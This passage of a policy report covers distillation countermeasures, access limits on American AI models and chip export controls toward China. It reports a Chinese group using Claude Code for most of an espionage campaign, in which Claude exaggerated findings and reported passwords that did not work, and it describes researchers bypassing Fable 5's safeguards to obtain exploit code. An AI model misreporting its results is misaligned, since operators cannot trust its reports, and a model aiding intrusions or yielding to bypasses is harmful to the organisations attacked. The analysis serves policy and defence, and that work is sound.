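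A provider can also keep a suspected distiller's account open and give it worse answers. NSA, CISA and FBI recommended this, advising companies to "subtly alter responses" so that the data is worth less. A ban alerts the distiller, who can then open another account, but slightly worse answers may go unnoticed and be used for training. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers, with no way of knowing.

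Anthropic had already run into this problem in June. When it launched Fable 5, it announced hidden safeguards that would make the model less useful for developing competing AI. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), it said it expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible after researchers objected that secretly weakened answers could distort their evaluations. WinBuzzer described the safeguards as measures against distillation, but in the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic said its distillation measures were already visible. In September, the agencies recommended much the same secrecy that Anthropic had abandoned in June.

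### What honest customers pay

Many developers shorten or edit long conversations to save money, and these edits now look like tampering. Anthropic has warned that software may need adjusting if it condenses earlier messages, inserts reminders or changes tools partway through a conversation. With OpenAI's newest models, such edits make the model discard its reasoning and redo it, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse.

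Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks under 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. A business that sends 100,000 requests a day could still have up to 100 wrongly blocked, and Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. OpenAI's November report does not give a false-alarm rate.

Researchers lose some freedom as well. OpenAI's new usage policy, also from 20 November, forbids using its models to create, grade or select training data for a competing model. Academics have often built on commercial models, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* mentions prominent early research on reasoning that relied on Gemini. The policy also requires relay services to get OpenAI's approval, which seems a smaller burden because companies that only build its models into their own apps are exempt. Stricter customer identity checks would add to these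 burdens.

Providers also give up revenue when they block distillers, who pay for what they use. Anthropic said it had turned away trillions of tokens of this business. Distillers could switch to a provider with weaker defences, so blocking by one company may only shift the copying to another.

### An information-sharing centre

If a campaign splits its requests evenly among four providers, each sees only a quarter of them. A payment card or internet address that appears at all four is suspicious, but the companies can notice the overlap only if they share information. OpenAI and Anthropic already share signals with other AI companies, and Anthropic also shares them with cloud providers and the authorities.

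The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a more permanent body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security. Banks and electricity companies have long used similar centres to share warnings with their competitors. An AI centre would need cloud companies and resellers as members, since much of the disguised traffic goes through them. In September 2026 the three agencies were still urging companies to set up industry-wide sharing, which suggests that the existing arrangements had gaps.

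Competing AI companies that agree on which customers to refuse may appear to be organising a boycott. An antitrust exemption like Representative Latta's would reduce that risk. Such an exemption should cover the sharing of technical signs of fraud but leave each company to decide whom to ban. Otherwise, the largest providers could use a shared blacklist against small competitors. Customers would also need a way to challenge a listing, because a mistake could shut them out of every major model at once.

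### Punishing the companies

Better defences make distillation more expensive, but a laboratory that gets caught loses little more than its accounts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* therefore proposes escalating penalties, beginning with the Entity List. To list a company, BIS needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company acts against American security or foreign policy interests. A listing could override the case-by-case review of H200 sales to the company and cut off its legal supply of advanced chips.

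Z.AI's case shows that listing a company does not necessarily stop it from copying models. BIS listed Z.AI in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but according to the three agencies, it had still distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. A relay service can sell a model's answers to a listed company as easily as to any other. Listed Chinese firms have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. As of June 2026, the BIS rule that would automatically cover majority-owned affiliates was suspended until November as part of a trade truce.

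*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the US blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. According to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026), the stated reason for listing DeepSeek was its support for China's military and intelligence services, not distillation.

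Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act could do much more. Just Security suggests a new executive order that would first target the relay operators and the individuals behind a campaign, and bar American cloud companies from supplying training compute to the laboratories. If the laboratories did not stop, the government would block their property and nearly all American dealings with them. That last step would also hurt American businesses that have built products on Chinese models, and China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, for which the United States has few other sources.

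Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions only for industrial-scale fraud. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three big laboratories but hurt everyone else. If sanctions are limited to industrial-scale fraud, relay operators look like the best first target, because they run the false accounts and one operator may serve several laboratories.

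Prosecution is harder. A charge under the Economic Espionage Act requires a trade secret, and a model's answers are hard to call secret when the provider sells them to the public. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate because the provider takes steps to conceal it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may fit better, since the laboratories used false identities to get around a ban on access from China. But the Supreme Court read that law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and a defendant could argue that the provider authorized its access by taking its money and answering its questions. Most of the likely defendants are also in China, which would make them hard to bring to trial.

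Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies has asked Congress to make it a crime to distil a model intentionally in breach of its terms of service. This would settle the legal question, but it would let companies write part of the criminal law. An American student who trained a small model on a chatbot's answers might commit a crime by breaching a clause she had never read.

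The US could also treat access to a model's abilities as a controlled transfer of technology. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants remote access to "controlled compute or model capability" to be treated as equivalent to an export. BIS could then require providers to get a licence before serving certain foreign customers, and could penalise those who obtained access by deception. The rule would be hard to write, because a model's answers are text and a single answer may reveal almost nothing. It would also fall mainly on American providers, because BIS can enforce it against them, and honest foreign customers would have to prove that they were not distilling the models.

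So far the government has responded to distillation with warnings, including a White House memorandum of 23 April on "industrial-scale" campaigns (cited in CNAS 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026) reports that the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October 2026. On 20 November OpenAI was still asking for legislation on sanctions, and by early December there was no publicly known prosecution or sanction for distillation. The State Department's October sanctions over the Google files concerned stolen documents, a much clearer case than distillation.

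Some people in the industry think companies' own defences are enough. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called distillation a technical problem, Semafor reported. David Sacks, who has served as the White House's AI adviser, has suggested that these defences could reduce the need for immediate government action.

### How much China gains

The three agencies called distillation the "core" of the Chinese firms' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Fedasiuk thinks ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not halt it. He attributes DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and considers Moonshot's work on teams of cooperating agents the company's own achievement.

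The volume of data partly supports Fedasiuk. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Most of a Chinese model's training data must therefore come from elsewhere. But a small amount of good data can have a large effect late in training, when a model learns to reason and use tools.

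DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 compares two ways of training the same mid-sized model. With reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 47.0 per cent on a mathematics competition. When it was instead distilled, by training on about 800,000 examples that came largely from R1, it scored 72.6 per cent. That is a very large gain, but the model was smaller than R1 and was trained with full access to R1's reasoning. A big Chinese laboratory that sees only summaries of Claude's reasoning, and can do extensive reinforcement learning of its own, would presumably gain less.

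The tests by OpenAI and Anthropic compare full reasoning with summaries, so they do not settle how much Chinese models gain from training on American outputs. Settling that would require comparing a leading Chinese model with the same model trained without those outputs, and nobody has published such a comparison.

The stronger defences of autumn 2026 are the closest thing to a real-world test. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but had not done so by the 26th. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also reports that the safeguards and the new limits on chips are causing serious trouble for Chinese developers.

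This evidence is thin. It rests on unnamed sources, and the chip rule of 19 November makes it hard to separate the two causes. On 23 November Z.AI released a different model, GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing one and says can match models three or four times its size. Fedasiuk predicted roughly this combination of a delay of some months and continued releases. Such a delay may still be valuable. CNAS argues that distillation lets Chinese developers lock in gains just as AI is about to speed up AI research, and a few months could matter more then than they do now.

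## Restricting access to American models that can aid espionage

Chinese spies can put an American model to work without copying it, simply by opening an account.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group broke into "a handful" of the organisations. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one database theft, the model worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

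Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Over ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned the accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities.

Some security specialists thought Anthropic had oversold the case. The researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic also named no victims and published no evidence for its attribution to the Chinese state. It estimated the model's share of the work partly from the speed and volume of requests, which is a poor guide to who did the difficult part. The estimated 10 to 20 per cent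 done by the human operators included deciding whom to attack and what to take. These are good reasons to doubt the percentage, but they cast less doubt on whether the campaign took place.

Less public detail is available about later cases. Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covers 37 numbered groups, but the company has numbered criminal groups as well as spies. The most serious reported case of 2026 is the suspected Chinese breach of federal networks with the AI tool Artex. Limits on access to American models could have hindered those hackers only if Artex depends on such a model.

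### Country blocks and identity checks

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, wherever they operate. These rules stop ordinary businesses that sign contracts in their own names, including the foreign subsidiaries of big Chinese companies. An intelligence service can evade them with a front company, a stolen account or one of the resellers that distillers use. The group Anthropic caught in September 2025 was using a product not sold in China.

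Customer verification means checking who a customer is, who owns it and where it operates. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a government identity document before they can use some of its advanced models through the API. This makes it hard for a reseller to run 20,000 false accounts, because it would need thousands of convincing documents. A spy agency that needs only ten accounts could more easily get past the check by forging papers or paying people to lend theirs. A check at sign-up also doesn't show who is using the account a month later.

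In June 2026 Representatives Moolenaar and Gottheimer proposed a similar duty for cloud providers, which would have to verify the identity of users of advanced chips, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* (2026). The bill covers chips rather than finished models, but a provider that sells both could use the same checks.

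### Early access and testing before release

A developer can also release a powerful model in stages, starting with vetted organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a similar scheme for security specialists.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards against hacking, was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release. Anthropic kept the two-tier arrangement in September, when it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners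 in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Staged release limits access to approved partners, which keeps out most spies and criminals but also a great many defenders. Outsiders can still get in through a partner's employees or contractors. Unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on its first day. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, objects mainly to the lack of accountability. Its paper *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that developers set access tiers ad hoc, without shared standards, and that those left out need published criteria and some form of recourse.

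Government testing before release is meant to find weak safeguards before attackers do, so that they can be strengthened for all users. It does not block particular users. By May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI and had completed more than 40 assessments, some on models with reduced safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Working with Anthropic, CAISI had found ways to bypass the company's safeguards, and Anthropic then fixed the flaws. But CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and White House officials forced out one director after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.

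Testers also miss problems. The government tested Fable 5 before its launch and approved the release, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters. Three days after the launch, the government effectively shut the model down.

### The Commerce letter of June 2026

On Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It reached the company at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

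Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

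Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has often used these letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

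The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for it: a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that may reach foreign military intelligence. The second is tied to specific countries, yet the order applied to Canadians as much as to Chinese nationals. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in June, would give BIS authority over remote access, which the order seemed to presuppose it already had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

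A second letter, on 26 June, partly restored the service by letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 companies and institutions had access, according to a source cited in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

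On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the change and Lutnick confirmed it. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, Mythos 5 to approved American organisations first. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on future releases. Commerce can reimpose the licence requirements if the company breaks these promises or circumstances change, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

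### What the shutdown cost

Hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because the company could not tell which of them were foreign. The security specialists who were using Mythos 5 to repair software lost access for two weeks. Within two days of the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to withdraw it.

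The order may have kept very little from China. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the demonstration attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has offered little evidence against it. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of Commerce handled such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

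The government had some reason to be cautious. Mythos 5 was the best hacking model available, Fable 5 was the same model with more safeguards, and officials could not have known in an afternoon how far the bypass went. If spies had used the bypass to break into a power company, restoring the safeguards later would not have undone the damage. But the danger came from one kind of use, and Lutnick restricted access by nationality. An order to switch off security work in Fable until Anthropic had fixed the fault would probably have dealt with most of the danger without affecting customers who used the model for other work.

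Anthropic made a modest repair. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also causes its models to refuse harmless programming requests more often. The company has also begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The scale would measure how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on added ability. The scale could give officials a reason to wait in a case like this, or to act quickly when a bypass is much worse.

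Kessler said that is-informed letters, unlike licence decisions, do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This makes them quicker to issue in an emergency, but it also leaves out the officials most likely to have asked what would happen to users in allied countries. Other developers now have to plan for a similar letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality.

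### Voluntary or compulsory review

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to settle how the government deals with models like these. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government develops a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom they may choose together with officials. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

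The order states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorize any mandatory licence for releasing a model. But it left the Commerce Department's export powers intact, and Commerce soon used them to much the same effect as a licence requirement. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's procedure. A developer might reasonably conclude that the procedure is effectively mandatory.

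The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme will have gaps if a major developer declines to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract hackers. Outsiders cannot judge how serious these problems are, because the White House shared the outline with a handful of companies in August but had not published it by 10 September. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it.

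Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a compulsory alternative, the American AI Security Act, on 18 September. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access before release. The agency would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill had not reached a floor vote by 20 September.

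Gottheimer argues that a voluntary scheme works only with companies that already want to cooperate. "While this process can't be bureaucratic, it shouldn't be optional," he said in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). Some of the main developers have come close to accepting this. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements in September, and Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law.

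Compulsory review would cover reluctant developers, and one rule for everybody would be fairer than private letters. Review would not necessarily have prevented the June shutdown, since Fable 5 had already been through government testing. It would also be of limited use unless the law set out what happens when a model does badly. The NSA has the best hackers in the government, but it is an awkward choice because it also spies on other countries. Foreign customers may suspect that it would keep some of the flaws a model finds for its own use.

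### Lost sales, privacy and open-weight models

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the 2025 ownership rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The indirect losses could be larger. RUSI argues that the June order showed allies they could lose a frontier model overnight, which strengthens the case for building their own or adopting Chinese ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Europe and Britain had other reasons to want independent AI, so the order can explain only part of their interest, but it made alternatives to American models easier to sell.

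Stricter checks also reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic retains customer data for Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and admits that this requirement has hurt it with customers. Identity checks mean that AI companies also hold passports and ownership records. State hackers might want to steal records of who uses American AI and for what, and the December security reviews found the two leading laboratories vulnerable to such hackers.

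Account restrictions don't affect models that anyone can download. If Chinese models are about seven months behind in hacking, as they are in general, then one as good as Claude was in September 2025 was available by around April 2026. Spies who run such a model on their own servers don't need an account and avoid the monitoring that exposed the 2025 campaign, so driving them away from American services can leave their victims without a warning. RUSI found that some open-weight models were close to the frontier on tests of hacking ability, although closed models were still better at the most difficult exploitation tasks.

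Access limits therefore mostly delay attackers, perhaps by a few months for each new model, and the value of that delay depends on how defenders use it. A country block alone does not help them prepare. If the approved list extends well beyond large American companies, early access is the best use of the delay because it lets a bank or a hospital supplier fix its software before a comparable model is free to download.

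## Limits on selling chips and chipmaking tools to China

Chip controls can reduce what a thief gains, though they do not prevent theft. A Chinese company that copied an American model would need chips to offer it to customers, and far more to train a better successor.

This argument is strong for companies but weak for spies. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore have to process 45 trillion tokens before running it used as much compute as training it did. A hacking unit that put a billion tokens a day through a stolen copy would need more than 120 years to reach that total.

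Such a unit would not need many chips either. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold a model with a terabyte of weights. Two servers would hold it comfortably. Export controls will not reliably keep two servers from a Chinese intelligence agency. But a shortage of chips could still stop the agency from attacking many thousands of targets at once, or stop a company from serving the model to hundreds of millions of people.

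A shortage of compute can also encourage copying. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told the House China committee that distillation is one way Chinese laboratories cope with limited compute.

### How the rules measure a chip

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips for China as a class in October 2022. It explained in the Federal Register (2022) that China was using advanced computing to make faster and more accurate military decisions. The rule covered chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its best chips with slower connections. As CSET explains, BIS dropped the connection-speed test in October 2023, so that slowing the chips' connections no longer exempted them from the rule.

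The main measure since then has been total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,600, as does one that performs 200 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

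A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the most restricted class. BIS also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that this prevents buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same combined power. According to Export Compliance Daily, the lower class begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

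Nvidia's specifications show how these limits work in practice:

| Nvidia chip | 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 trillion | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its total processing performance (TPP) is only 32 points under the 2,400 limit. Its die area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a performance density of 2.9, which is also below the 3.2 limit. The H200's TPP is more than three times the threshold for the most restricted class and 6.7 times that of the H20.

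TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, which often determines how fast the chip can run a trained model. The H20 is weak for training, but it reads memory faster than Nvidia's much more powerful H100. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip with similar bandwidth. The government relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from its H20 sales to China.

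### The January 2026 rule for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), put the change into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, but Blackwell chips meet neither.

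Several conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The amount of a product it ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, for example, it could ship up to 500,000 to China. The product must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a new chip designed only for China would not qualify.

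The other conditions concern security. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. BIS can check the supply conditions much more easily, because it can count shipments. A laboratory can measure a chip, but American officials can't easily see what a data centre in China does with its chips.

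There appears to be no public count of how many H200s China has received. In April the House Select Committee on the CCP reported that Beijing had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese AI firms. Chinese cloud providers had reportedly ordered hundreds of thousands more. Actual deliveries may be far lower than these approvals and orders suggest. Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by early December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter.

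### How far behind China is in compute

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the world's largest. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* attributes the difference to chips, not electricity, which China has in abundance. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States.

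American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. For 2026, Chan cites expected production of 750,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950PR chips, and another Chinese firm, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 of its own. Meeting these targets depends on Chinese factories, which have struggled to mass-produce advanced chips without too many defects.

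Huawei says the 950PR performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, roughly half that of an H200. All 750,000 chips that Huawei planned to make would therefore match the processing power of about 380,000 H200s, slightly fewer than the 400,000 H200s that could have reached China in 2026.

Huawei has also had help from abroad. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, made nearly three million of the chiplets at the core of a Huawei AI processor, believing they were for another Chinese company, Sophgo. Huawei's later 910C processor uses two such chiplets, so three million could supply up to 1.5 million processors, more than seven times the American estimate of Huawei's 2025 output. A January 2025 rule requires chipmakers to check such orders more carefully, but designers can still avoid it by keeping their chips below 30 billion transistors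 and leaving out high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. The House committee wants BIS to remove these exceptions.

Even without export controls, Chinese laboratories would have less compute than Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, because Chinese companies spend much less. Those four planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan's April figures. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year.

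Chinese models lag American ones by much less than the compute gap might suggest. Chan thinks Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones through some combination of efficient design, smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. Controls have probably slowed them, but nobody can observe how good their models would be with unrestricted chips. Companies also need compute to offer a trained model widely, and Chinese chips are increasingly good enough for this. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

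### The argument over older chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December that China should be able to buy earlier generations of American technology so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). He mainly has in mind dependence on software. Most Chinese AI firms still write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and rewriting them for another company's chips is expensive. Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made a related argument in a BIS press release when the H200 rule came out, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

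Supporters also say that sales to China pay for American research and take customers from Huawei. In a 2025 Hudson Institute report, *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, Turkel supported strict enforcement but warned that overly broad controls could push other countries towards Chinese suppliers.

The effect of selling Nvidia chips to China depends on whether they replace Huawei chips or add to them. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sale gives China more compute without reducing Huawei's sales. That is probably the situation now, since Chan considers factory capacity China's main near-term bottleneck. If Chinese factories caught up with demand, Huang's argument would become much stronger, because American sales would then take business from Huawei.

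Beijing also seems unwilling to become dependent on American chips. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Chinese chips took 41 per cent of the domestic AI chip market. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had held at least 90 per cent. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, China has been steering less demanding work to domestic chips while using H200s to keep its best models competitive. If so, China would benefit from American chips without relying on them for most of its work.

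Another objection is that chip sales to China use scarce supplies. The committee points out that the factories that package AI chips and the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory could not meet demand in 2026. An H200 for a Chinese customer uses memory that could have gone into a chip for an American customer. The January rule includes a certification about foundry capacity but none about memory.

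The case for selling a chip is strongest when China can already make something similar in volume. In 2026 that was roughly true of the H20 but not of the H200. The committee describes Huawei's 910C as comparable to the H100, an older Nvidia chip, but Huawei could not make nearly enough 910Cs.

### Why the tools may be a firmer bottleneck

A chip provides only its own computing power, whereas a chipmaking machine can help produce chips for years. The House committee therefore treats chipmaking equipment as the foundation of the AI supply chain, and attributes China's weaker chips, use of foreign data centres and lagging models to its limited access to that equipment.

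Equipment is also easier to control than chips in some ways. Only a few companies make the most important machines, chiefly ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. An advanced lithography machine, which prints a chip's circuits onto silicon, can be as big as a bus and needs the maker's engineers to install it, so it is much harder to smuggle than a server. A Chinese chipmaker also cannot rent one over the internet.

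Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories have to use older deep ultraviolet ones and expose the same layer of a chip several times to print finer details than the machine could in one pass. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects, so fewer chips work and each costs more.

The United States and its allies never banned sales of older chipmaking machines to all of China. Their restrictions mainly covered sales to particular advanced factories, and other Chinese factories kept buying. China spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. Its share of ASML's deep ultraviolet sales rose from 26 per cent to 70 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Five Chinese companies already under American restrictions were among the toolmakers' top customers in that period.

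Factory-by-factory rules are hard to enforce because a buyer can say a machine is for ordinary chips and later use it for advanced ones. American inspectors need Beijing's permission to visit, may wait weeks or months, and are accompanied by Chinese security escorts. A new factory can also finish buying its equipment before anyone restricts sales to it. In April 2026 the chipmaker Huali was reportedly preparing an advanced production line in Shanghai and was not on the Entity List.

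The committee's case for a countrywide ban is persuasive, but the ban would come late. China had been the world's biggest market for these tools for four years and had stockpiled many of them. Stopping new sales would not disable those machines. Advanced tools need regular parts, repairs and software updates, so limits on servicing may matter more at first. Chinese factories could partly work around those limits, since they have already improved older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers, according to a Financial Times report that the committee cites.

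China is also building its own equipment. Chan says that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has begun testing the first Chinese-made version of the more advanced type of deep ultraviolet machine, and that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. A prototype is still far from a machine that runs reliably in a factory, and he thinks commercial use is probably years off.

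### What the controls cost

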